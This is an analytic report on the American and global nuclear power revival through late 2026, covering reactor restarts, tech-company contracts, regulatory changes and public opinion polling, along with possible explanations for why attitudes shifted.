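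Long contracts also pay for larger upgrades. Vistra's chief executive says in World Nuclear News' *Meta announces 'landmark' agreements for new nuclear* that Meta's commitment provides "the certainty needed to invest". Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* describes a $4.3 billion deal that adds 890 megawatts at existing plants, or about $4,800 per kilowatt. The Crane restart should cost about $1,900 per kilowatt, while the new Vogtle reactors cost $15,900, which helps explain why the companies turned to old plants first.

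The agreements for small modular reactors and other new designs are far less certain. (TerraPower's 345-megawatt reactors are slightly too large to count as small by the usual definition.) Amazon's 5 gigawatts is a target, and Kairos plans to start supplying Google through the Tennessee grid around 2030, from a plant of only 50 megawatts.

Regulators have begun to approve such projects. In 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed construction of the country's first small modular reactor, at Clinch River in Tennessee, after a 14-month review, according to the NRC (2026). On November 9 it issued a permit for four X-energy reactors at Long Mott, beside a Dow chemical site in Texas. Newsroom America's *NRC Issues First High-Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactor Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026) notes that the plant will mainly make steam for Dow and that it needs a separate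 license to operate. August's *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump* (2026) reports that Dow has not decided whether to build it. Amazon will not know what these reactors cost until one is finished.

### The three restarts

The federal government is lending up to $4.4 billion to return three plants to service. Together they can produce 2.25 gigawatts, a little over 2 percent of the capacity of existing American reactors.

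| Plant | Megawatts | Closed | Federal loan | Main buyer | Stage reached by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades, Michigan | 800 | 2022 | $1.52 billion | Two power cooperatives | Fuel loaded, tests remaining |
| Crane, Pennsylvania | 835 | 2019 | $1 billion | Microsoft | Environmental review complete |
| Duane Arnold, Iowa | 615 | 2020 | up to $1.9 billion | Google | Licensing under way |

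Palisades is the furthest along, and no technology company is backing it. In March 2022 Jigar Shah, who ran the Department of Energy's loan office, emailed Holtec International, which was about to buy the plant and dismantle it, to set out the subsidies it could get for reviving the plant (Tobias 2026, *Is America Headed Toward a New “Nuclear Golden Age”?*). Holtec, which had never operated a nuclear plant, applied for federal money about a week after completing the purchase.

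Restarting Palisades has taken longer than Holtec expected. In November 2025 the company still aimed to restart the plant that year, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Crane restart boosted by $1B LPO loan*. It then missed a target of early 2026. Workers began loading fuel in late August but stopped in September after one fuel assembly tilted over, and engineers designed and built a machine to retrieve it. In October the energy secretary, Chris Wright, predicted a restart as early as the end of November, according to Carmody and Smith's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (2026).

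Palisades missed that date too. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reported on November 30 that all 204 fuel assemblies were in place and the reactor vessel was closed. Operators still had to test the safety systems, heat and pressurize the coolant, start the chain reaction and connect the generator to the grid. Holtec's contracts with the cooperatives require the plant to be in service by March 2027. No commercial reactor is known to have generated electricity again after its owner began to decommission it.

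Crane has had fewer setbacks. Constellation now expects to restart the reactor in the second half of 2027, not in 2028 as it first planned, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Second-quarter updates from Constellation*. A shortage of grid capacity threatened to delay its full output, so in June 2026 federal energy regulators let the company transfer 760 megawatts of connection rights from a Philadelphia-area plant, as World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reports. In September the NRC concluded that the restart would have no significant environmental impact, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026).

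Duane Arnold is the furthest from restarting. Its owner, NextEra Energy, signed a 25-year contract with Google in October 2025 and plans to deliver power by early 2029. The NRC issued a favorable preliminary environmental finding in the summer of 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE loan, task force report spur nuclear momentum in Iowa* (2026), but the plant still needs licensing approvals.

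### Price mattered more than stigma

These three plants closed for economic reasons, not because of public fear. Gallucci's *Shuttered nuclear plant in Iowa gets $1.9B federal loan to restart* attributes the closures to the cost of repairs and relicensing and to competition from gas and cheap renewable energy. Exelon, Constellation's parent company at the time, closed the Three Mile Island reactor because it was losing money and Pennsylvania's legislators would not subsidize it. In Iowa, projections showed customers saving $300 million if cheaper sources, including wind, replaced Duane Arnold. A windstorm damaged the plant in August 2020, two months before its planned closure. Palisades closed when its owner, Entergy, left the wholesale electricity market, according to KSL's *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand*.

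Three Mile Island is the clearest case, because the accident there did more than any other to give American nuclear power its stigma. The plant's surviving reactor still ran for decades, until cheap gas made it unprofitable. Then demand for electricity grew, prices rose and a rich customer offered a 20-year contract. These changes are enough to explain why the owner changed its mind, without a comparable change in local feeling.

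A legal ban rooted in stigma, like Germany's, could still have stopped the restarts. But governors supported the American projects, no state law blocked them, and administrations of both parties lent them money. Higher prices gave the owners a reason to restart the plants, and weaker opposition allowed them to do so.

### Did the buyers make nuclear power respectable?

Technology companies arrived too late to have started the change in opinion. Polls showed majorities of Americans in favor of nuclear power by 2023, the year before Microsoft's contract for Crane. California's legislature voted in September 2022 to keep Diablo Canyon open, and Shah emailed Holtec even earlier. Both events preceded the release of ChatGPT that November, which began the rush to build AI data centers. Investors from the technology industry had supported pro-nuclear groups for years, but they were individual donors,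 not large companies buying power.

The companies may have strengthened the change in opinion after it began. In March 2025 Amazon, Google and Meta endorsed the goal of tripling the world's nuclear capacity by 2050. A utility that proposes an upgrade can now point to contracts with some of the world's most valuable companies. These contracts probably matter most to investors, executives and state officials, who are more likely than the public to follow such deals. Their effect on everyone else is harder to judge, because support in polls rose both before and after the contracts were signed.

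Constellation renamed its reactor at Three Mile Island "Crane," after a former chief executive of Exelon. The change suggests that the company did not think Microsoft's involvement was enough to remove the stigma of the old name. Nuclear power could also lose some support through its association with technology companies, because many communities now oppose data centers.

### Who else pays

When a data center buys the output of a running reactor, other customers may have to rely on more expensive plants. This concern held up Amazon's first arrangement at Susquehanna, which was to supply the neighboring data center directly. In November 2024 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees wholesale electricity markets, rejected a request to increase that supply. Amazon and the plant's owner, Talen Energy, later agreed to send the power through the public grid, so Amazon contributes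 to the cost of transmission.

The data center's own demand is the main cause of higher bills, and changing the contract does not reduce it. A gigawatt campus raises demand by a gigawatt whichever plant it signs with, and prices rise unless supply grows too. Restarts are better for other customers in this respect because they add supply, but Crane's output would cover only part of one such campus.

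Constellation's chief executive, Joseph Dominguez, opposes making data centers wait for new plants. In the American Nuclear Society article, he warns that the country might as well "hand over the keys to China". His argument supports accepting the extra demand but does not settle who should pay for it. NextEra's chief executive, John Ketchum, says that Iowa's residential customers will pay none of the costs of restarting Duane Arnold because Google's contract covers them. Utility Dive asked the Department of Energy how the federal loan fits a pledge to protect households from the cost of data center infrastructure, but the department did not immediately reply (*NextEra secures $1.9B DOE loan for Duane Arnold nuclear restart*, 2026).

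Taxpayers also carry part of the risk. Jack Spencer of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told McDermott that he could not think of a worse use of public money than the restarts, since private demand for the electricity is already enormous. Jennifer Gordon of the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, called the loans a "terrific" way to get needed power. Spencer's objection is persuasive for Crane, whose owner already had a customer and a plan before it received the loan.

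Palisades depended much more on public money. Besides the loan, the Department of Agriculture awarded $1.3 billion to the two cooperatives that will buy its electricity, and Michigan gave Holtec $300 million. That $1.6 billion, unlike the loan, does not have to be repaid. It comes to about $2,000 per kilowatt, slightly more than the planned cost per kilowatt of the Crane restart.

### The executive orders of May 2025

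On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed four executive orders meant to speed up nuclear construction. They set a goal of raising American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. One order directed the Department of Energy to support restarts and upgrades and to have ten large new reactors under construction by 2030. Another let the department approve some test reactors without a Nuclear Regulatory Commission license.

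The most disputed order required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on extending the lives of existing ones within 12. The commission also had to rewrite its regulations and weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. The order called for the NRC to reconsider the assumption that the risk from radiation is proportional to the dose, however small, and the rule that plants keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. The following month Trump dismissed one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson.

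Supporters of the changes think rules based on this assumption make plants spend heavily to avoid doses too small to have any measurable effect. Slow reviews are also expensive, because a developer pays staff and interest while it waits. Opponents reply that an effect can be real even if it is too small to detect, and the NRC supported the assumption in 2021, when it rejected petitions to drop it. They also fear that a regulator under pressure from the White House will hesitate to say no.

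The recent permits do not settle the dispute. The NRC finished its safety evaluation of Long Mott a month early, which it credits to a core team of experts and close work with the applicant. A review can be faster because less time was wasted or because reviewers asked fewer hard questions, and its length alone does not show which. Larson (2026) takes the optimistic view in a trade magazine article, *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate*.

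Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists worries more about the plants themselves. Most American reactors date from 1970 to 1990 and were designed for the natural disasters of that era, but climate change is making extreme weather more frequent and severe. He told McDermott that owners could make the closed plants fit to run by meeting the right safety standard and spending enough, but that this was not happening. The restart at Palisades continued in October despite findings about safety and the work environment (Combs, 2026, *Palisades nuclear reactor restart continues despite work environment safety findings*).

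Looser rules could also endanger the industry's recovery. If an accident followed a hurried review, the public would have reason to doubt every other plant the same regulator had approved. Democrats, who won control of Congress in November 2026, will oversee the NRC from January. They are unlikely to turn against nuclear power altogether, since the House recently passed six nuclear energy bills with support from both parties.

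## How much of the stigma was gone by late 2026

By late 2026, politicians from both American parties were voting for nuclear energy bills. Public opinion had shifted too, and polls showed that about six in ten Americans approved of nuclear power. But roughly half still opposed a plant in their own area, and many doubted that their neighbors shared their approval. Construction had changed even less than opinion in the countries where opinion turned, and Chinese and Russian companies were building most of the world's new reactors.

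### Approval in general

Since 1994 the polling company Gallup has asked Americans whether they favor or oppose nuclear energy "as one of the ways to provide electricity".

| | 1994 | 2001 | 2006 | 2010 | 2016 | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In favor | 57% | 46% | 56% | 62% | 44% | 49% | 51% | 55% | 61% |

American support for nuclear power rose 17 points between 2016 and 2025, but it was still one point below the 2010 record and only four points above the 1994 figure, which comes from a joint poll with an energy industry group. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S* reports that a majority was opposed only in 2016. That was five years after the Fukushima accident, and Riffkin (2016), in *For First Time, Majority in U.S. Oppose Nuclear Energy*, thought cheap fuel was a likelier reason than fear. The American stigma therefore seldom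 took the form of majority opposition to nuclear power as such, so a majority in favor doesn't prove that the stigma has gone.

The share of people strongly opposed is more informative. In Gallup's polls, it fell from 27 percent in 2022 to 22 percent in 2023 and 15 percent by 2025, slightly below the 17 percent of 1994. The share strongly in favor rose from 21 to 29 percent between 2022 and 2025.

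In March 2026 Gallup asked whether the country should put more, less or the same emphasis on each of six energy sources. For nuclear power, 46 percent wanted more, 25 percent less and 26 percent the same (Gallup, 2026). In 2019, 32 percent had wanted more and 35 percent less. The 46 percent who wanted more in 2026 is the highest share since Gallup began asking the question in 2013, and nuclear power was the only source to gain support after 2021. Solar and wind lost support over those years but were still more popular, at 66 and 55 percent.

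Support is also lower when people are asked to endorse government action. Pew Research Center's *Americans' Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026) reports that fewer than half of Americans thought the federal government should encourage nuclear production, with 54 percent of Republicans and 38 percent of Democrats in favor. Support had grown in both parties since 2022, and they disagreed less about nuclear power than about other energy issues.

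### Why the polls differ

Other pollsters have found quite different levels of general support.

| Poll | Date | What people were asked about | In favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | March 2025 | Using nuclear energy for electricity | 61% |
| Pew | April–May 2025 | Building more nuclear plants | 59% |
| ecoAmerica | 2026 | Supporting nuclear power | 58% |
| Bisconti | May 2026 | Using nuclear energy for electricity | 77% |

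Bisconti's result stands out, even though *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) used almost exactly Gallup's wording. Timing is one reason for the 16-point gap between the two pollsters. In Bisconti's 2025 survey, 28 percent were opposed, which implies that about 72 percent were in favor, so the gap in the same year was about 11 points.

The answer options explain a little more. Everyone in Bisconti's survey is either for or against, while 4 percent of Gallup's respondents in 2025 gave no opinion. If Gallup's figure is recalculated without them:

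*61 ÷ (61 + 35) ≈ 64 percent in favor*

That still leaves eight or nine points to explain. Gallup telephones a random sample of adults, while Bisconti surveyed 1,016 members of an online panel, chosen to match the population. People who join such panels may differ from others in ways the matching misses, and people may also answer differently on a screen than they would to an interviewer.

The share of people who strongly favor nuclear power was nearly the same in Gallup's 2025 poll (29 percent) and Bisconti's 2026 poll (30 percent). But Bisconti found 47 percent somewhat in favor, compared with Gallup's 32, and only 5 percent strongly opposed, compared with 15. The additional support in Bisconti's poll is therefore lukewarm, and Bisconti describes most of the public as "fence-sitters" with changeable opinions.

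The pollsters' own sympathies are a weaker explanation. Bisconti's report advises readers on how to strengthen support for nuclear power, but ecoAmerica, which found support 19 points lower, also favors it. ecoAmerica is a climate group that wants nuclear, wind and solar power to work together. It surveyed 1,133 people for *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* (2026), and 17 percent chose "not sure" on a question about data centers. If its question on nuclear power offered a similar option, that would help explain the lower figure.

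A pollster's sympathies may matter more in its choice of questions. ecoAmerica also asked about turning retired coal plants into nuclear plants "if it could help provide cleaner and more reliable energy", and 72 percent were in favor. The question included the benefits but no cost or risk.

Polls by Gallup, Pew and ecoAmerica are close enough that the best estimate is that six in ten Americans support nuclear power. It is less clear whether support was still growing in 2026. Bisconti reported that support had returned to the record high in its own polling, but ecoAmerica's figure was unchanged from 2025 and nine points higher than in 2018.

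Many supporters of nuclear power also still worry about it. In ecoAmerica's survey, 73 percent of respondents were concerned about health and safety, down 7 points since 2018, and 72 percent about waste, down 12 points. Concern about cost had risen by 5 points to 70 percent. If 58 percent of the public support nuclear power and 73 percent worry about its safety, at least 31 percent must do both, which means that more than half of supporters still have some of the old fear.

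### A plant nearby

Gallup also asked people five times between 2001 and 2007, and again in 2026, whether they would favor "a nuclear energy plant in your area".

| Year | Favor | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 34% | 63% |
| 2004 | 37% | 59% |
| 2005 | 35% | 63% |
| 2006 | 42% | 55% |
| 2007 | 40% | 59% |
| 2026 | 45% | 53% |

Opposition in 2026 was 10 points lower than in 2001 but only 2 points lower than in 2006. To judge whether such a change is real, one has to allow for the chance that either sample was unrepresentative. The 2026 poll has a margin of error of 4 points. Carroll (2006), in *Majority of Americans Support Use of Nuclear Energy*, gives 5 points for the earlier one, because Gallup put the question to only 498 people. The margin for the difference between two separate polls is larger than either:

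*√(4² + 5²) ≈ 6.4 points*

The true change since 2006 could therefore be anything from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 4. The two polls provide no evidence that Americans are more willing to live near a reactor than they were during the previous revival.

The 2026 result looks somewhat better for nuclear power when compared with the average of all the earlier polls. Local opposition averaged about 60 percent from 2001 to 2007 and was almost 7 points lower in 2026. If each of the earlier polls had a margin of error of 5 points, their average has a margin of about 2.2, and the difference between that average and the 2026 figure has a margin of about 4.6. The fall is larger than that, so local opposition has probably declined, though not by much in 20 years.

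Local acceptance still lags behind general approval. In 2006, 56 percent favored using nuclear energy and 42 percent favored a local plant, a gap of 14 points. In the most recent figures, the gap is 16 points, with 61 percent favoring nuclear energy in 2025 and 45 percent favoring a local plant in 2026.

Americans' views on a local nuclear plant differ more by sex than by party. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that 67 percent of women opposed one, compared with 38 percent of men. That gap of 29 points exceeded the 19-point gap between the parties. Sixty-one percent of men wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, compared with 31 percent of women. Japanese polls on restarts show a similar divide between men and women. Adults under 35 were almost evenly split on a local plant, while 59 percent of those 55 and older were opposed.

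Some supporters of nuclear power would still prefer that a plant be built elsewhere. Of the 46 percent of Americans who wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, 71 percent would accept a plant in their area, which means only about a third of Americans both wanted more nuclear power and would accept a plant locally.

Bisconti got a far more favorable answer by specifying the place. Seventy percent found it acceptable to add a small modular reactor next to the existing nuclear plant nearest their home. Bisconti argues that "your area" is too vague, because someone in the middle of a city might reject any large industrial site there. That criticism is fair, but the nearest nuclear plant can be hundreds of miles away, so many respondents were accepting a reactor near other people. Only 24 percent had heard of small modular reactors.

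Better evidence comes from people who already live near a plant. In a 2022 survey of Americans within 10 miles of one, Bisconti found that 78 percent would accept a new reactor there and 86 percent a small modular one. Familiarity, jobs and tax revenue may have made these residents more favorable, and people who fear reactors may have avoided the area or moved away. In Japan, opposition is similarly lower in the towns that host the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant than in cities farther away.

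Developers who build at existing plants can therefore expect much less resistance than Gallup's 53 percent suggests. A large expansion would eventually need new sites, where residents aren't used to living near a reactor.

### What people think their neighbors think

Stigma also depends on what people expect others to think. In Bisconti's survey, 77 percent favored nuclear energy, but only 58 percent thought most people in their community did. Bisconti calls this difference a perception gap and takes it as a sign that stigma persists.

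The mistake is larger than the 19-point difference. If 77 percent of the country is in favor, nearly every community should have a majority in favor, unless opponents are heavily concentrated in certain places. Nearly everyone should then have said their community approves, but about 42 percent did not.

A perception gap can keep a stigma going after most people have stopped sharing it. Supporters who expect disapproval have a reason to keep quiet, and their silence makes support seem rarer than it is. Suppose that 77 people in a town of 100 support nuclear power but only one in five says so, while four in five of the 23 opponents speak up. The town then hears from about 15 supporters and 18 opponents. A mayor who relies on what people say will conclude that a reactor would be unpopular, and a company may not propose one. Without a proposal, residents have no occasion to find out what the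 others think.

This kind of stigma can also end abruptly. Supporters learn from a published poll or a referendum that they are a majority, and each one who then speaks up makes it easier for the next to do so. Some of this may already be happening, since 44 percent of Bisconti's respondents thought national opinion was becoming more favorable to nuclear power and 27 percent thought it was becoming less favorable.

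Two things limit what we can conclude from the gap. First, if Gallup's general figure of 61 percent is closer to the truth than Bisconti's, more communities have a majority against nuclear power than Bisconti's figure suggests. Second, some people asked about their community may have thought the question was about a plant there. They would have been right to expect opposition, because 53 percent of Americans oppose a local plant.

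The balance of strong opinion also depends on the question. In Bisconti's survey, strong supporters of nuclear energy in general outnumber strong opponents by six to one. But when Gallup asked about a local plant, 34 percent were strongly opposed and 18 percent strongly in favor. If people with strong feelings are the most likely to attend public meetings, there will be more opposition at a town's meeting about a proposed plant than in a national debate about energy.

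### What has been built

The change in opinion is hard to see in the world's electricity supply. Reactors produced a record 2,702 terawatt-hours in 2025, but that was only 9 percent of the total, according to World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). The share was about 17 percent in the mid-1990s, and since then nuclear output has grown a little while the world's electricity use has grown much faster. Solar and wind together produced twice as much electricity as reactors in 2025, according to Green's *Nuclear power's quarter-century of stagnation has no end in sight* (2026). Green is a critic of nuclear power and draws on the *World Nuclear Industry Status Report*, an annual review of the industry.

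By the World Nuclear Association's count, three reactors started up in 2025, one each in China, Russia and India, and seven closed. Political decisions caused four of the closures, three of them under Belgium's since-repealed phase-out. The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy Review 2026* puts both the capacity added and the capacity lost at 3 gigawatts, which left the world total at 420 gigawatts.

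New openings are a slow measure of opinion, because reactors completed from 2023 to 2025 took almost 11 years to build on average. Companies ordered most of them well before the polls changed. Construction starts reflect opinion sooner, and they have increased. The World Nuclear Association counts 11 in 2025, and only 2009 and 2010 had more in the past 40 years. *Nigeria Among Over 50 Countries Eyeing Nuclear Power Development* (Mojeed, 2026) reports another eight in the first half of 2026. By mid-2026, builders had almost 90 gigawatts of capacity under construction, the most in more than 35 years.

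Very little of this construction is in the countries where public opinion made news. Construction began on 11 reactors in 2025, nine in China and two in Russia. Over the past decade, 94 percent of the reactors that entered construction were of Chinese or Russian design. When the IEA published its review, advanced economies were building seven reactors with a combined capacity of 9.5 gigawatts: two each in Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and one in Slovakia. Neither the United States nor France, the country that relies most on nuclear power, was building any.

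Russia is also the main exporter. In mid-2026 its state company, Rosatom, was building 22 reactors in nine other countries, according to Green. All other exporters together were building four. European politicians have promoted nuclear power as a way to depend less on Russian gas, yet Hungary and Slovakia, both members of the European Union, are buying reactors from Russia.

### Whether construction will catch up

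Cost is the main reason to doubt that Western countries will build much more nuclear power. Couture and van de Wiel put Olkiluoto 3 at $7,800 per kilowatt and Hinkley Point C at $14,200 to $19,800. Estimates for Sizewell C, the next British plant, rose from $26 billion in 2020 prices to $50 billion in 2024 prices. Inflation accounts for less than half of that increase.

Delays add interest to these costs. If a builder has borrowed $10 billion at 7 percent, each extra year costs it $700 million. Couture and van de Wiel argue that most utilities cannot carry such risks alone and that indebted governments are less able to help than they once were.

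The International Energy Agency is more optimistic. Its *World Energy Outlook*, published on November 19, 2026, raised projections for nuclear power after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. World Nuclear News' *Energy crisis reinforces comeback of nuclear power, says IEA* (2026) gives nuclear capacity in each of the agency's three main scenarios, starting from 420 gigawatts.

| Scenario | Gigawatts in 2035 | Gigawatts in 2050 |
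|---|---|---|
| Policies already in place | 583 | 825 |
| Stated policies | 592 | 886 |
| Net zero emissions by 2050 | 734 | 1,203 |

The International Energy Agency thinks nuclear power could now grow faster than electricity demand, which would end the long decline in its share. Green considers a further decline "certain". But the agency's director, Fatih Birol, stresses that its scenarios describe what would follow from certain policies and are not forecasts. Stated policies can fail, and even if governments carry them out, capacity only about doubles by 2050. It triples, as 38 countries have now pledged, only in the scenario that works backward from the goal of net zero emissions.

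The stated-policies scenario would also require a sharp increase in pace. Capacity would have to grow from 420 to 592 gigawatts by 2035, or about 17 gigawatts a year after closures, following a year with no net growth. The reactors under construction in mid-2026 would supply roughly half of the increase if all of them opened by 2035 and no existing reactors closed. Builders would have to start the rest within a few years, along with replacements for old plants. The average reactor is 33 years old, and those that closed in 2025 had reached almost 49.

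The two outlooks conflict less than they seem to, because their evidence comes largely from different countries. Couture and van de Wiel's cost figures are mostly Western, while the agency expects much of the additional growth in China and the United States. The Chinese projection is more credible than the American one, since China has been starting about nine reactors a year. Chinese projects also run late, and those begun between 2010 and 2020 took about 45 percent longer than planned, but builders finish them. One reactor that opened in 2025 took just over five years to build.

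Growth in American nuclear power has to come from restarts, upgrades, longer lives for old reactors and new plants, most of which are not yet under construction. Regulators have already licensed several reactors to run for up to 80 years. But the country has few closed plants left to reopen, so growth on the scale the government wants depends on building new reactors for far less than the last ones cost.

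## Which explanations of the reversal hold up

Opinion on nuclear power changed well before construction did, and there are at least six explanations for the change in opinion. In Europe and Japan, the best-supported trigger is the jump in energy prices and the fear of shortages in 2021 and 2022. Climate arguments and years without a major accident had already made people more receptive, and political parties influenced whose opinions changed most. American support rose more gradually, and no single cause explains it as well as the energy crisis explains the change in Europe and Japan.

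Each explanation predicts when support should have risen, where, and among whom.

| Explanation | When support rises | Where | Among whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate concern | As worry about the climate grows | Countries trying to cut emissions | People worried about the climate, who also want more wind and solar power |
| Energy prices and security | When fuel becomes expensive or scarce | Countries exposed to fuel prices | People worried about bills or shortages, who also accept other fuels |
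| Fading memory and new generations | Slowly and steadily | Everywhere, but latest in Japan | Young adults |
| Cues from parties and leaders | After leaders change position | Countries where they did so | Those leaders' supporters |
| Information and advocacy | After campaigns reach the public | Countries with strong campaigns | People who have learned more |
| New buyers and designs | From about 2023 | Mainly the United States | People who have heard of them |

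Several of these causes can work together, so a failed prediction shows only that a factor was not the main trigger.

### Climate concern

European opinion does not fit the explanation that people turned to nuclear power mainly to cut emissions. Such people should also have wanted more wind and solar power and less coal. But Brugidou and Bouillet found that support for coal plants in six Western European countries rose by 39 percent between 2021 and 2022, relative to its starting level. Support for nuclear power rose by 28 percent and for gas by 18 percent. Support for renewable energy was flat or fell, although it often stayed above 70 percent.

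The relative figures exaggerate coal's gains compared with nuclear power's, because coal probably started from a lower level of support. For example, a rise from 20 to 28 percent of the public is a relative increase of 40 percent but a gain of only 8 points. Nuclear power gained at least 12 points in five of the six countries. Still, growing concern about the climate cannot explain any increase in support for the most polluting fuel.

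American opinion moved in a similar way. Business Journal Daily's *Americans' support for renewable energy declines, Pew survey finds* (2025) reports that between 2020 and 2025, support for more wind power fell from 83 to 68 percent and for more solar power from 90 to 77 percent, while support for more nuclear plants rose by 16 points. Republicans accounted for most of the decline in support for renewables. In March 2026, Pew Research Center found that 28 percent of Republicans wanted the country to prioritize renewable energy over fossil fuels, down from 65 percent in 2020. Republicans as a group therefore became more favorable to both nuclear power and fossil fuels over the same period.

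Climate concern did not grow at the right time to explain the reversal either. *America's voting public shows inertia on climate change* (American Nuclear Society, 2024) describes surveys by Stanford University and Resources for the Future, a research institute. The share of Americans who considered nuclear power a good way to make electricity had risen since 2013, but their views on climate change had hardly changed. In Sweden, Green Party supporters should care about the climate more than most, but their support for nuclear power hardly grew. *Public Attitudes to Nuclear Power in Sweden 2024* (Axelsson, Holmberg and Stenman, 2025) reports that the share of Swedes who wanted to use nuclear power in the long term rose from 31 percent in 2020 to 50 percent in 2024, but only from 18 to 19 percent among Green Party supporters.

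A steady concern can still help change opinion if people begin to connect it with a different solution. In Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020*, Americans who wanted more nuclear plants most often cited their low carbon emissions. The reason people give for an opinion may not be what first led them to it, but the climate argument probably mattered more to Democrats, whose support for wind and solar power stayed high. The share of Democrats in favor of more nuclear plants rose from 37 to 50 percent in three years (Pew Research Center, 2023).

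British researchers tested the climate argument directly in a 2005 survey of 1,491 people, reported in *Climate change or nuclear power-No thanks!* More respondents would accept nuclear power if they believed it helped to limit climate change, but very few preferred it to renewable energy. The researchers called this attitude "reluctant acceptance".

*Nuclear power, climate change and energy security* (Corner, Venables and colleagues, 2011) used a later survey of 1,822 people. According to a summary by the energy research center UKERC, about a third of Britons favored nuclear power unconditionally, and a small majority favored it if it would help to tackle climate change. About as many favored it if it would improve energy security, so the climate argument was no more persuasive than the energy security one. In both cases, respondents also had to assume a benefit that opponents would dispute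 in a real debate.

The climate argument lost support in Japan after a nearby accident. PoliticsHome's *British public split on nuclear power* reports that the share of Japanese people who would accept new reactors to tackle climate change fell from 33 percent in 2007 to 22 percent in 2011 and 17 percent in a later survey.

### Energy prices and security

The shortage of 2022 fits the European evidence much better. It explains why support for coal, gas and nuclear power rose together, and so quickly, in countries with very different nuclear policies. In Switzerland, support for the continued use of nuclear power rose from 44 percent in February 2022 to 52 percent that July, then fell to 49 percent a year after the first poll. In the last poll, 87 percent of supporters gave sufficient electricity supply as their main argument, according to World Nuclear News' *Polls find strong support for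 nuclear in UK and Switzerland*. The Swiss Nuclear Forum, an industry association, commissioned the polls. In Japan, too, much of the jump in support for restarts came in the first half of 2022.

A survey of individuals in the two largest EU economies is consistent with this. In *Public perceptions of energy security risks and energy transition support*, Sloot, Limbach and colleagues (2026) asked 1,004 people in Germany and 1,006 in France how much they worried about blackouts, dependence on imports, the cost of energy, and the environmental impact of the energy system. After controlling for the other worries, age, sex, education and income, they found that in both countries support for nuclear power was higher among people who worried more about cost and lower among people who worried more about environmental impact.

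This is nearly the opposite of what the climate explanation predicts. But people worried about the environmental impact of energy may be thinking of radioactive waste as well as carbon dioxide, and a survey taken at one time cannot show that worry about bills changed anyone's mind.

*The Impact of Russia's Invasion of Ukraine on Germany's Energy Choice Attitudes* (2024) offers more direct but weaker evidence. In an online survey of 600 people in Germany in August 2022, many said the invasion had led them to support running existing nuclear and coal plants as much as possible. They also became more supportive of renewable energy. The researchers collected all the answers on one Sunday with a questionnaire in English, so the sample probably differs from the German public.

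Surveys that question the same people before and after a shock give better evidence of cause, but few researchers have published any on this subject. A master's thesis, *Impact of the outbreak of the Russo-Ukrainian War on German citizens' attitudes*, uses German data of this kind and a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how opinion changed in groups that an event affected to different degrees. It concludes that the war made views of the green energy transition more negative. That agrees with the European polls on renewables, but a single thesis is limited evidence.

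In the United States, energy prices explain the longer history of public support for nuclear power better than they explain the 2020s. Gallup's *Americans' Support for Nuclear Energy Highest in a Decade* reports that Americans have generally been more open to nuclear power when oil was expensive. Oil averaged about $80 a barrel in 2010, when support reached its record of 62 percent, and about $44 in 2016, when support fell to 44 percent. Oil produces almost none of the country's electricity, so the connection presumably comes from a general worry about energy.

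Other years don't fit. Support for nuclear power was 57 percent in 1994, when oil cost only about $16 a barrel, and 51 percent in 2022, when it cost about $100. By 2025 the price had fallen to around $70 and support had risen to 61 percent. Gallup also found that the share of people worrying "a great deal" about the availability and affordability of energy fell from 47 percent in 2022 to 35 percent in 2025, just as support for nuclear power was rising fastest.

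Differences in support by income also weaken the price explanation. High bills hurt poorer households most, but in Gallup's March 2026 poll only 35 percent of people with household incomes under $50,000 wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, compared with 58 percent of those with incomes of $100,000 or more. Sloot and colleagues also found more support among higher-income people in Germany and France. But in Bisconti's 2026 survey of Americans, 44 percent of people who called energy a very serious problem strongly favored nuclear power, compared with 20 percent of everyone else.

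Part of the conflict disappears if a price shock makes people reconsider nuclear power and many keep their new opinion after energy becomes cheap again. Gas prices in Europe fell a long way after 2022, but support in Sweden dropped only from 54 to 50 percent and then held, and support in Japan did not fall. Such gains can still disappear over several years of cheap energy, as they did in the United States between 2010 and 2016.

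### Fading memory and new generations

New generations replace old ones too slowly to explain the reversal. The effect on opinion is roughly:

*rise in support = share of adults replaced × difference in support between new and departing adults*

New adults replace about 1.5 percent of a country's adult population each year, or about 3 percent over two years. Even if every new adult supported nuclear power and every departing one had opposed it, support would rise by only 3 points. In Sweden it rose by 23 points between 2020 and 2022, so most of the new supporters must have changed their minds.

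The age pattern also differs between countries. In Japan, young adults are the most in favor of restarts and the oldest are the most opposed. In Gallup's 2026 poll, Americans aged 35 to 54 were the most likely to want more emphasis on nuclear power, at 51 percent, compared with 40 percent of those aged 18 to 34 and 44 percent of those 55 and older. In Sweden in 2024, people aged 30 to 64 were also the most positive, at 53 percent, compared with 45 percent of those under 30 and 46 percent of those 65 and older. In Britain, support had grown in every age group since June 2021, according to polling by the consultancy Stonehaven cited by World Nuclear News.

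Young Americans were, however, more willing than older people to accept a nuclear plant in their area. Someone with no memory of Three Mile Island or Chernobyl may find a nearby plant less frightening without thinking the country needs more plants.

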